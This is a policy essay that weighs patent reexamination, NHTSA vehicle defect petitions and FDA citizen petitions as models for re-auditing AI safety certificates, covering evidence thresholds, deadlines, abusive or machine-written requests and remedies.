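Each of the three results of a patent reexamination has a counterpart for a safety finding.

| Result | Mug patent | One-in-1,000 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim stands | The limit stands, and any temporary filter can go |
| Narrowed | The claim covers only magnetic lids | The limit holds only with the filter on, or the certificate promises a weaker limit |
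| Cancelled | Anyone may make the mug | The model has no certificate |

Narrowing would probably be the most common result, as it is for patents, and often the most useful. If the chat model meets its limit only when the filter is on, the certificate can require the filter, so customers know they have to keep it on. The re-auditor should not be able to widen the certificate, just as a patent owner cannot broaden a claim during reexamination. A developer that wants a stronger certificate can pay for a new audit.

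Doubtful cases should be resolved differently than they are for patents. In reexamination, a patent claim survives unless the evidence shows that it is more likely than not unpatentable. Suppose the re-auditor sends the planned 17,000 prompts and gets 14 harmful answers. That rate, 0.08 percent, is below the certified limit, but the plan allowed only ten harmful answers. The re-auditor has not shown that the model breaks its limit, but the new data don't support that limit with the confidence stated in the certificate. With 95 percent confidence, they support a limit of only about 1 in 775, so the certificate should be revised to that limit.

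When a patent is cancelled, its owner immediately loses the right to stop others from making the invention, but cancelling a safety finding has an effect only if a law or contract depends on it. Under California's SB 813, which makes audits voluntary, the developer could go on selling the model without a certificate. Lawmakers would have to decide which uses require a valid finding and how long customers have to switch when one ends. If the developer has already released the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the ruling can only serve as a warning to the people who hold them.

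## How could the procedure be abused or overwhelmed?

Some people would request a re-audit to hurt a rival, extract money or cause delay, and even honest requests could arrive faster than a re-audit body could handle them. The US patent office has faced both problems since 2025, when it began refusing most petitions for inter partes review and challengers turned to reexamination instead. A re-audit body could have a harder time, because software can write thousands of requests and a developer can retire the disputed model or wait for the critic to give up. Every safeguard against these problems would also turn away some honest requests.

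### The surge in reexamination requests

The patent office took up 68 percent of petitions for inter partes review in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* (2026), an article by the law firm Manatt, reports that the share fell to 50 percent in 2025 and 38 percent by June 2026. The office was refusing many petitions for reasons unrelated to the prior art, such as the age of the patent or a lawsuit already under way. Companies soon filed far fewer petitions, with 355 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 compared with 1,361 in all of fiscal 2025.

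Reexamination requests rose from 407 in fiscal 2024 to 495 in fiscal 2025, and another 223 were filed in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 alone, according to Cooley's *New Ex Parte Reexamination Procedure at USPTO*. *New Patent Owner Filings Expected To Drive Down Reexams* (Davis, 2026) puts that quarter at nearly 300, perhaps because some counts include requests that the office found defective. By Unified Patents' count, requests peaked at 331 between April and June 2026 and fell to 198 in the next three months. Those 198 and the 831 recorded by June make about 1,030 for fiscal 2026, roughly twice the 2025 total.

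Fiscal 2025 averaged about 124 requests a quarter, so 223 was 1.8 times the usual load. IPWatchdog reports that the unit handling reexaminations had lost 32 percent of its staff by February 2026. If all of those staff were still there in fiscal 2025, each remaining examiner had about 2.6 times as many new requests as before (1.8 divided by 0.68). This figure is only illustrative, because it is unclear when the cut began, and the increase would be smaller if some staff left earlier. Unified Patents' counts suggest a similar increase, from about 1.5 new requests per active examiner in early 2025 to 3.8 in the third quarter of 2026.

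The office still meets its three-month deadline for deciding on requests, so the delay comes after that decision. It closed only 166 reexaminations between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would need about two years to finish the 1,354 still open, even with no new requests. A re-audit law that set a deadline only for the first decision would risk the same delay.

Examiners have also become harder to convince, and have granted only about 86 percent of the requests filed since early April 2026. The pressure may now ease, because judges at the patent board resumed deciding on 16 November which petitions for inter partes review are strong enough to hear (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*). But the director was expected to keep the power to refuse petitions for other reasons, and that power caused much of the surge.

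The surge came because another route for challenging patents narrowed, not because patents got worse. An AI re-audit body would be exposed to the same kind of surge from the start, since the public has almost no other way to force a ruling on a safety finding. People would bring it complaints about privacy, copyright or rude answers as well as evidence of mistaken audits. Its budget should therefore rise with demand. If 20 re-audits a year would cost developers $9 million, a surge like the patent office's would raise the cost to about $19 million.

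### Requests that repeat an earlier challenge

The office's main legal tool against repetition is section 325(d) of the patent statute. It gives the director discretion to reject a request because someone has already presented "the same or substantially the same prior art or arguments" to the office.

A challenger may try to use reexamination to revive arguments that failed in another proceeding. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Slams USPTO for Granting Ex Parte Reexam* (2021) describes how Alarm.com filed 14 petitions for inter partes review against Vivint, another home-security company. Three of the petitions challenged the same patent. The board rejected the first two of those three as too weak and refused the third because Alarm.com was using the earlier decisions as a guide to fixing its mistakes. Alarm.com then put largely the same arguments into a reexamination request, and the patent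 office granted it.

The appeals court ordered the office to end the reexamination, as Sterne Kessler's *In re Vivint, Inc* explains. The office had refused a petition because of Alarm.com's abusive conduct, so it could not reasonably accept a nearly identical request that was even more abusive. But the court held that the arguments still raised a new question. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the reasoning: a question stays new until the office has decided it on the merits. The director could therefore still have started a reexamination of Vivint's patent without a request from Alarm.com.

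Dismissing an abusive request that raises a good question is sensible, as long as someone still takes up the question. A re-audit body that dismisses a request as abusive should have to decide, in writing, whether to pursue the evidence itself.

The patent office's more recent decisions have been less consistent. On 22 May 2026 it refused a request from the company Geotab. *Discretion All the Way Down* (Jones, Aguilar and Obi, 2026) describes this as using one discretionary refusal to justify another. Nobody had ruled on the merits of Geotab's earlier petition, but *Reexams Are an Alternative, Not a Fallback* (Mintz, 2026) points out that the office counted that petition's documents as already "presented". The office refused the whole request, including one patent claim that the petition had not challenged and some documents it had not cited.

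The office refused six requests, including Geotab's, under section 325(d) between mid-May and the end of June. Of the 70 later decisions that Sterne Kessler reviewed, 57 discussed section 325(d) but none refused a request because of it, so the six refusals don't appear to have started a crackdown. In three other cases, the office declined to apply the section even though the new request partly overlapped with a petition it had earlier refused on discretionary grounds. The 70 decisions run only to 22 July, and the office's practice may have changed since.

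Some patent owners want the office to use the power more widely. Examiners have been considering it only when someone has challenged the patent before. IPWatchdog argues that the power should also cover documents the original examiner saw. The statute's wording allows that, but routinely using the power this way would undo much of Congress's 2002 change, which let requesters return to a document that an examiner had misread.

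A rule against repeated evidence would catch even less in AI than it does in patents, because every batch of test prompts is technically new. Suppose a critic tests a model every week with 1,000 fresh prompts. Even if the model fails at exactly the certified rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one batch in a year will contain four or more harmful answers. The re-audit body should therefore ask whether it has already answered the same question, and pool the new batch with all earlier ones.

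The Geotab approach would also give developers a way to cheat. A developer could arrange for a friendly outsider to file a weak request about toxic gas, wait for the body to reject it, and then argue that someone had already presented the issue. An earlier request should therefore block a later one only if the body decided the question after a proper test.

### The owner's paper before the decision

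The USPTO's other recent filter, the *Pre-order Procedure regarding Substantial New Question determination in ex parte Reexamination Proceedings* (2026), applies to requests filed since 5 April 2026. After receiving a copy of the request, the owner has 30 days to submit up to 30 pages, free of charge, on why the office should not reopen the patent. The owner may attach a declaration but may not argue that section 325(d) applies.

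The requester normally cannot reply to the owner's paper. If that paper misrepresents the facts or the law, the requester may respond in up to ten pages within 15 days, but must pay a fee and persuade the office to accept the response. The office restricts replies because the original request has no page limit and the decision is due within three months.

Lawyers expected owners to use the opportunity to file papers against requests. One told Davis that owners would respond "uniformly", and another said that their arguments would give the office "ammunition" for refusals. In practice, owners filed a paper against only 109 of the 274 requests that Unified Patents could check, or 40 percent. The office refused 14.8 percent of requests when the owner had filed a paper and 14.0 percent when the owner had not, a difference of about one case among the 149 decisions where the owner had filed.

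The papers therefore don't seem to explain why refusals have risen, though the comparison is not a fair test. If owners mostly wrote papers against the strongest requests, the papers may have helped them more than it appears. Refusals may instead have risen because examiners have become stricter with everyone, as Unified Patents believes, or because the newer requests are weaker.

In a re-audit, a developer with a legal department could fill 30 pages in a month far more easily than a lone critic could answer them in 15 days, so giving each side ten pages would be fairer. Wrongly refusing a re-audit would also do more damage than wrongly refusing a patent reexamination. A company sued for infringement can still argue in court that the patent is invalid, but a critic who hasn't been injured usually can't bring a case.

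### What owners and challengers say

Patent owners complain that they can never win for good. IPWatchdog's *The Reexamination End-Run* describes a petition to the patent office in which Security First Innovations says that IBM lost its bid for an inter partes review and, a few days later, refiled essentially the same document as a reexamination request. IBM acknowledged that the grounds were "in substance, identical". The new request also kept a lawsuit between the two companies on hold for longer.

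C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) makes the broader case for patent owners. In 2008 several senators warned that a large manufacturer might drag small patent holders into expensive challenges and wait "until they run out of money". C4IP reports that 54 percent of petitions for inter partes review challenge a patent that faces several petitions, and that each petition requires its own response, expert declarations and schedule. McDermott recounts that the technology company Adeia reported receiving ten anonymous reexamination requests between October 2025 and April 2026, after more than ten years without one against any of its patents.

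These complaints deserve weight, but the 54 percent figure covers every challenger, and an owner that sues ten companies over one patent should expect more than one of them to challenge it. C4IP has better evidence of repeated challenges by a single company. It cites a 2018 study, which found that 56 percent of Apple's petitions challenged claims that Apple had already challenged.

Challengers see the recent changes as an attempt to protect patent owners. Foley & Lardner expected them to view the new paper as a way to make refusals easier. A former patent judge predicts in Bloomberg Government's *Squires Helps Patent Owners Again With Latest Challenge Tweak* (2026) that more refusals would send more disputes to court, where challengers do badly, especially in Texas. The office's director, John Squires, told Congress in March that he wanted to restore "fairness and balance" after defendants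 had repeatedly attacked patents.

Both sides have a point, and which is right depends on why the first challenge failed. The owner should not have to answer the same documents again if the office has already read them and found them weak. But if the office refused to hear the challenge because the patent was old, the second filing may be the first chance for anyone to judge the argument.

### Challenges filed for money

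The best-known abuse of a patent challenge involved an inter partes review filed by OpenSky, one of the two outsiders that copied Intel's petitions against VLSI. OpenSky's founders set it up within weeks of the jury's award against Intel, and it had no product that VLSI could accuse of infringement. In *OpenSky v. VLSI* (2022), Kathi Vidal, then the patent office's director, found that OpenSky had offered to undermine its own case if VLSI paid it. She took away OpenSky's active role but let Intel, which had joined the case, continue. She later ordered OpenSky to pay VLSI more than $400,000 in legal costs.

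OpenSky could seek payment for weakening its own case because a challenger in an inter partes review supplies evidence throughout. A reexamination requester has little to sell except a promise not to file. Keeping the critic involved in a re-audit would recreate part of OpenSky's opportunity, so the re-audit body should run its own tests and be free to continue without the critic.

The law should also forbid developers from paying anyone to withdraw a request or keep quiet about a fault. It should still let companies pay researchers who report faults to them first, as many do, because this is often the quickest way to get a fault fixed.

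A rival developer would be more interested in creating bad publicity for a competitor than in getting a settlement. It could file a request on the day the competitor launched a product, and the headlines would appear long before any result. Keeping requests confidential until the re-audit body had repeated the test would remove most of this incentive. Users would learn of real faults a little later, but the delay would be only days if the test required only sending prompts.

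### Machine-written requests

A patent challenger typically pays a lawyer thousands of dollars to write a reexamination request, which limits the number of weak requests. AI models can now do much of that drafting, and in a re-audit they could also run the tests. Suppose someone uses software to test 1,000 certified models with 1,000 prompts each and to write a request whenever it gets four harmful answers. At $5 a model, the answers would cost $5,000.

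If every one of those models failed at exactly its certified limit of 1 in 1,000, about 19 would produce four or more harmful answers by chance. If they all failed half as often, about two would. The resulting requests would be truthful and look much like the honest critic's, with real answers and a complete log. The body could repeat each test with new prompts, which would usually leave one or none of the 19 false alarms. But scoring 19,000 answers by hand at a minute each would take more than 300 hours, so the body would need software to read machine-written requests.

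Machines can also find real faults faster than people can repair them. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model for finding security flaws in software and kept a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Some reports were probably recent, and some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger did not show, but the gap is too large for these reasons to explain all of it.

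Most of the unfixed flaws may never hurt anyone. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded by mid-November, and attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them. It is hard to know which ones. A re-audit body could face the same problem if critics' software proved hundreds of minor faults in certified models. Cancelling a certificate for each fault would teach customers to ignore cancellations, and a developer that fixed faults in the order they arrived might reach the toxic gas problem last.

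### Developers who outlast their critics

A developer can abuse the procedure too, usually by making it long and expensive. It could dispute the scoring of every answer, send thousands of pages of records the week before a deadline, or ask for repeated extensions. The critic may be responding in the evenings, without pay. The re-audit body should therefore be able to finish the case even if the critic gives up, and it should charge the developer for the extra work caused by baseless objections.

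An easier tactic is to retire the disputed version. This gains the developer little if the challenge carries over to the next version and repeated replacements don't reset the deadlines. Developers also retire models for ordinary reasons, such as cost, so retirement alone should not count as evidence of guilt. If no successor exists and nobody can still use the old model, the body can reasonably record its findings and close the case.

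### Safeguards and the honest filers they would deter

| Safeguard | Abuse it would limit | Honest filers it might deter |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Mass filing | Students, ordinary users and small charities |
| Refundable deposit | Mass filing of unchecked results | Careful researchers whose evidence may be a fluke |
| Consolidation | Many cases about one fault | Later filers with better evidence |
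| Sanctions | False logs and extortion | People afraid of making an innocent mistake |
| Triage by severity | Trivial requests that delay urgent ones | People with small or slow-moving harms |

Challengers respond to fees. In September 2012 they filed 241 reexamination requests in the two weeks before a fee increase, more than the patent office received in all of fiscal 2020. But a large fee would deter the wrong people from requesting re-audits. A rival hoping to win $1 million of business would pay the patent office's $13,545 fee, while the critic, whose 1,000 answers cost $5, would probably give up.

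A deposit works better if honest filers can expect to get it back. The patent office may refund part of its fee when it refuses a request, which reflects the smaller amount of work done but makes a bad request cheaper than a good one. It would be too harsh for a re-audit body to do the opposite and refund only the requests that its own test confirmed. Suppose the critic's four harmful answers leave a 40 percent chance that the model fails 0.4 percent of the time, and that it otherwise fails at the certified limit. A second batch of 1,000 prompts would then contain four or more harmful answers only about 24 percent of the time, so an honest critic would lose the deposit about three times out of four.

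The body should instead return the deposit whenever the requester has submitted a complete log and a test that others can repeat, whatever the result. Software could generate many requests that meet those conditions, so the deposit should rise with the number of requests. It might be $500 for each of a person's first three requests in a year and then double with each further request, so the tenth would require $64,000. Accredited organisations that file for other people would need an exemption. The body would also have to know who was behind each request, or one person could file under 50 names.

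Combining requests about the same certificate would probably save the most work for the least harm. If 20 people questioned one certificate, the body could run one test with 17,000 prompts, and the developer would reply only once. The body should choose the best evidence from all 20 requests. If it used only the first, a weak request from the developer's friend could decide the case for everyone.

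Sanctions suit deliberate abuse, such as hiding the batches that found nothing or demanding money to stay silent. But they can deter honest requesters when the rules are hard to follow. McDermott reports that when the patent office proposed making requesters name everyone behind a request, two Japanese industry associations warned that fear of being penalised for an accidental omission would discourage filings. One asked for a chance to correct honest mistakes. A re-audit body should allow such corrections, and should penalise both developers and critics who lie to it.

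In a surge, the body would have to rank cases by severity, but if it used only that ranking, some people would never get an answer. Suppose it can handle 20 cases a month and receives 30, of which ten concern severe harm. If it always takes the severe cases first, it has ten places left for 20 lesser ones, and the queue grows by ten every month. Someone treated unfairly by a hiring tool could wait years behind newer, slightly more serious complaints. Filling the ten remaining places by lottery would give each lesser case a fair chance. The body would also learn about faults that nobody had thought serious, including a few it had wrongly ranked near the bottom.

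## Do product-safety petitions offer a better model than patents?

Product-safety regulators have stronger powers than patent examiners, but people who petition them have a weaker right to an answer than people who request a patent reexamination. Regulators of cars and medicines can demand a company's records, run their own tests and get a dangerous product fixed or withdrawn, which patent examiners cannot do. But petitioners may wait years for a decision, and no set amount of evidence obliges the regulator to investigate. The critic who drew four harmful answers from 1,000 prompts would be more likely to get a ruling under the patent model, but a safety regulator that took up the case would be better placed to get the chat model fixed.

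### Petitions about dangerous vehicles

Under section 30162 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, any interested person may ask the Secretary of Transportation to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles these petitions for free. According to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30162*, petitioners must state the facts they claim make an order necessary and briefly describe the order.

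Almost anyone can file a product-safety petition. Lakafossis (2023), an engineer in Athens, argued in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars* that drivers get used to the cars braking by themselves and then press the accelerator by mistake. In September 2026 another petitioner complained that Tesla's Robotaxis were speeding through school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA began reviewing that petition 16 days after receiving it (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

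NHTSA first does a technical review, which may include checking its own files or demanding data from the manufacturer. It has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. Under *49 U.S.C. § 30162*, as published by FindLaw, it must promptly begin a proceeding if it grants the petition, or publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, if it doesn't. An investigation can end with an order to notify owners and fix the defect. Until then, people can usually keep buying and driving the cars.

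The law sets no standard of evidence for granting a petition. A March 2026 NHTSA notice lists what the agency may consider, including its resources and priorities, the chance of finding enough evidence to prove a defect, and the chance of winning in court. In *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, which rejected an earlier complaint about Teslas accelerating, NHTSA asked whether an investigation would be likely to end in a recall order. This test is harder to meet than a substantial new question of patentability, and it resembles the "reasonable likelihood" of success that inter partes review requires. NHTSA can also refuse a well-supported petition because it has more urgent work.

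A petitioner whose defect petition is refused has little chance of overturning the decision in court. The U.S. Code lets people harmed by a new vehicle safety standard challenge it in an appeals court, but that provision does not cover refused defect petitions. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court held that judges could not review NHTSA's refusal to investigate, since the agency's rules let it weigh its own resources and priorities. The patent office's refusal to order a reexamination also cannot be appealed, but the office has much less freedom to refuse.

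### A deadline that NHTSA often misses

The Transportation Department's inspector general audited NHTSA's investigations in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). The defect petitions in the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for 339 days on average, nearly three times the legal limit. NHTSA took 331 days to grant one petition and 695 days to deny another. The one petition in the 2021 sample had been open for 175 days. The samples are small, and some of the cases were still open when the auditors counted the days.

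NHTSA staff blamed delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence and slow exchanges with manufacturers. They also said leaders needed extra time to word denials tactfully. A re-audit body could avoid that last delay by giving officials a fixed list of grounds for refusal, as the patent office does.

Extra staff might not solve the rest, since NHTSA's defect investigation divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many investigations each year as before. Granting a petition also starts another wait. In the 2018–2019 sample, preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average, and the engineering analyses that can follow them for 1,001 days. The average patent reexamination takes about 25 months, which is less time than those engineering analyses had been open.

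The agency's deputy head, Sophie Shulman, replied that missing internal targets did not show that its safety work was inadequate. She said in Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) that NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before it holds a manufacturer responsible for a fix. The evidence partly supports her. In 2019 NHTSA opened 88 investigations but oversaw 966 recalls, and the auditors found that manufacturers often agreed to a recall before the agency opened a case. But this does not help a petitioner the agency has not answered.

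Several petitions about Tesla have taken even longer than those in the audit.

| Subject of the petition | Filed | Denied | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery software updates | September 2019 | September 2021 | 24 months |
| Sudden acceleration | December 2019 | January 2021 | 13 months |
| Drivers pressing the wrong pedal | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 months |
| Sudden acceleration, blamed on electronics | June 2023 | December 2026 | 41 months |
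| Door releases that are hard to find | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

*Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the most recent of these denials, and *US Rejects Petition to Recall 2.2 Million Teslas Over Sudden-Acceleration Claims* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates.

NHTSA denied all five petitions, but they concerned one company and some were weak, so they are a poor guide to how often it grants petitions in general. In *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), NHTSA told Lakafossis that it had found only a handful of relevant collisions, and that data from those cars showed they had responded properly to their drivers. In the door case, Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* reports that the only matching complaint came from the petitioner himself. In response to a separate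 petition, NHTSA nevertheless agreed to start writing new door rules for the whole industry. A patent examiner could not do the same, because an examiner can rule only on the patent under review.

Some people also file petitions to make money. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) identifies the man who filed the December 2019 petition as a known short-seller of Tesla shares, who stood to profit if the price fell. NHTSA could check the cars' own data, so it did not have to decide whether to trust him.

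### The petition about Tesla's battery updates

The first petition in the table concerned battery-management software that Tesla changed remotely before and during the inquiry. Remote changes would pose the same difficulty for a regulator examining software that steers or brakes a car.

In May 2019, after several Teslas had caught fire around the world, the company began sending its cars new battery software. Some owners then found that their cars had less range. On 17 September 2019 Edward Chen, a lawyer who was also suing Tesla on owners' behalf, asked NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) quotes his allegation that Tesla was using the updates to "mask and cover-up" a dangerous fault. His petition covered two named versions of the software and "all subsequent updates", so Tesla could not escape it by releasing another version.

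The allegation mattered because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the cars' owners. If Tesla had found such a defect and dealt with it through a routine update, it would have avoided a recall while some owners lost part of what they had paid for.

NHTSA demanded records from Tesla. *Battery Management Software Updates* (NHTSA, 2021) reports that Tesla had sold about 61,800 cars covered by the new software in the United States, but the software limited battery voltage only in cars with a history of heavy fast charging. By August 2021, it had done so in about 2,060 cars. The agency found 52 complaints of lost range, and according to the cars' logs, the limit had been active in 30 of those cases. Meanwhile, Tesla sent out further updates that restored some or all of the lost capacity and improved battery monitoring.

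Two of the five fires in the petition occurred in China, in cars that had a history of hard use, had just finished fast charging, and were parked with a nearly full battery and the cooling switched off. The other three fires did not fit this pattern, and two of those had started outside the battery. NHTSA knew of no fire linked to fast charging in the United States, and of none anywhere since May 2019. It concluded that an investigation was unlikely to end in a recall order and denied the petition on 28 September 2021, 742 days after the date of Chen's letter. It added that it could still act if new information appeared.

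The updates also began in May 2019. The lack of later fires could mean that the cars never had a widespread defect, or that they had one and the updates fixed it. Two matching fires are too few to show which is true. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether the cars were still dangerous in 2021, and NHTSA's answer to that question looks reasonable. But the lawyer had also asked whether Tesla had hidden a defect in 2019, and the denial did not settle that. A re-audit body that ruled separately on whether a finding was right when issued and whether it still held would have had to answer the question about 2019.

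The owners got some compensation in court instead. In 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the lawsuit over the reduced voltage.

### Checking whether an update worked

NHTSA has since paid closer attention to software updates in investigations it opened itself. When it examined Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, it reviewed the changes Tesla had made in response to known crashes. The next stage, which NHTSA (2026) opened in March, covers the timing and purpose of the updates and Tesla's own assessment of how they affected safety.

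Another case comes closer to a re-audit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software because the cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Waymo had reported no collisions, so the agency was willing to act before anyone was hurt. But it opened the query almost a year after the fix was installed, and a parent with a video of a taxi passing a school bus could not have made it start sooner.

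### Citizen petitions to the Food and Drug Administration

A citizen petition can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from almost any administrative action, from changing a warning label to withdrawing a drug. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016) gives annual totals of 74 to 102 petitions for fiscal years 2008 to 2015. Petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavourable data they know about. In a re-audit, a complete log of tests would likewise disclose unfavourable results.

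FDA's regulations give it 180 days to respond to an ordinary petition, but it can respond by saying only that it needs more time. In 2002, groups opposed to the abortion drug mifepristone petitioned against its approval, and FDA denied the petition in 2016. A petitioner must show a concrete injury to challenge a final decision in court. When some of those groups sued, the Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not shown such an injury (*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, 2024).

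The standard depends on what the petitioner wants. The test for withdrawing an approved drug would suit AI better than the patent test in some respects. FDA may consider clinical experience that was not available when it approved the drug, as well as tests by new methods. It weighs these with the original evidence to decide whether the drug is still shown to be safe. Doubt therefore counts against the maker, whereas in a patent reexamination it favours the owner. The drug normally stays on sale until FDA has offered the maker a hearing.

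FDA can also order new studies and repeat a petitioner's tests, as it did with the heartburn drug ranitidine. In September 2019 Valisure, an independent laboratory, petitioned for a recall after finding more than 3 million nanograms of a probable carcinogen in single tablets. The acceptable daily intake is 96 nanograms. FDA found that Valisure's method, which heated the samples, produced the chemical, and FDA found far less of it in its own tests at lower temperatures. But further tests showed that the chemical could build up in storage, and in April 2020 FDA asked companies to withdraw every ranitidine product. Valisure's figures greatly overstated the amount in the tablets, but its petition helped expose a real fault. If FDA had judged only the paperwork, it could easily have rejected the petition or accepted the wrong figure.

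### Petitions against competitors

Drug companies have often used citizen petitions to oppose cheaper rivals. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* describes a study in which Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, found that brand-name drugmakers filed 92 percent of the petitions from 2011 to 2015 and that FDA denied more than nine in ten.

Congress passed special rules for such petitions in 2007. If a petition concerns a pending application for a generic drug or a similar product, FDA must decide within 150 days and may not delay the application unless public health requires it. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* counts 265 of these petitions resolved by September 2023. FDA denied 189, granted 10 and partly granted 58, and petitioners withdrew 8. For 2011 to 2015, FDA's figures show that it denied 69 percent outright, or 93 percent if partial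 grants count as denials. Carrier may have counted them that way, which would make the petitions look somewhat less successful than they were.

Formal delays seem to be rare. RAPS's *FDA raises concerns with 505q petitions* describes one approval that FDA held up for 28 days, and FDA reports none for fiscal 2023. In 2019 the agency warned that it would name petitioners whose main purpose was delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. It received four 505(q) petitions in fiscal 2023, compared with 28 in 2014. FDA thinks its warning may have contributed to the fall, though this can't be proved from the numbers.

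FDA has mostly met the 150-day deadline, but partly by taking staff from other work. The law also gives petitions with this deadline priority over petitions about the safety of drugs already on sale. Legislators drafting a re-audit law could make the same mistake if they gave developers a firm deadline for lifting a restriction but gave critics none for getting a ruling.

### How the procedures compare

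| | Patent reexamination | Vehicle defect petition | FDA citizen petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Anyone, for a fee | Any interested person, free | Any interested person, free |
| Threshold | A substantial new question | None fixed; NHTSA weighs the evidence and its own priorities | Depends on the action requested |
| Duty to answer | Within three months; almost always met | Within 120 days, with published reasons for a denial; often missed | Within 180 days, but FDA may say it needs longer; 150 days for petitions about pending generics |
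| Changed products | The owner may amend the claims on the record, but not broaden them | NHTSA can examine updates and check whether a fix worked | Makers need FDA's approval before most major changes |
| Remedy | Claims confirmed, narrowed or cancelled | Recall, or new rules for all manufacturers | New warnings, further studies or withdrawal |

### The case for patents

A requester at the patent office knows what to prove, and the office must reexamine the patent if it finds a substantial new question. The office also nearly always decides on time. NHTSA's task is harder, because an examiner can read an old patent in an afternoon while a vehicle investigator may wait months for data. But NHTSA also makes its first decision harder than it needs to be. The patent office first decides only whether the question deserves an answer, whereas in the battery case NHTSA spent two years collecting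 records and studying fires, officially just to decide whether to open an investigation.

The critic has particular reason to prefer the patent threshold. NHTSA denied the battery, pedal and door petitions partly because so few incidents had occurred, and the critic's four harmful answers have injured nobody. A regulator with a long queue could reasonably put them last, but under the patent test they would probably be enough to require a re-audit.

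### The case for safety petitions

An obligation to proceed can waste money when the stakes are low, whereas a regulator with discretion can focus on the most dangerous faults, provided it weighs the risks. The inspector general found no priority score in 41 percent of NHTSA's records of potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks.

Investigative powers are a stronger argument, because they allow a person who knows about a fault to file without proving it. The petitioner with three videos of speeding taxis does not know how often the cars speed, but NHTSA can ask Tesla for the records. Similarly, an AI regulator could start from one pupil's screenshot of a chemistry tutor's answer and search the developer's logs for similar answers. That pupil could not file under the reproducible-evidence rule, even though the rule suits most re-audits.

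A recall also reaches people who have never heard of the dispute, because it requires the manufacturer to fix the product. Cancelling a certificate creates no such duty. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, a fix could reach every user the same day. Waymo's school-bus recall shows the risk of closing a case before someone has tested the repaired version.
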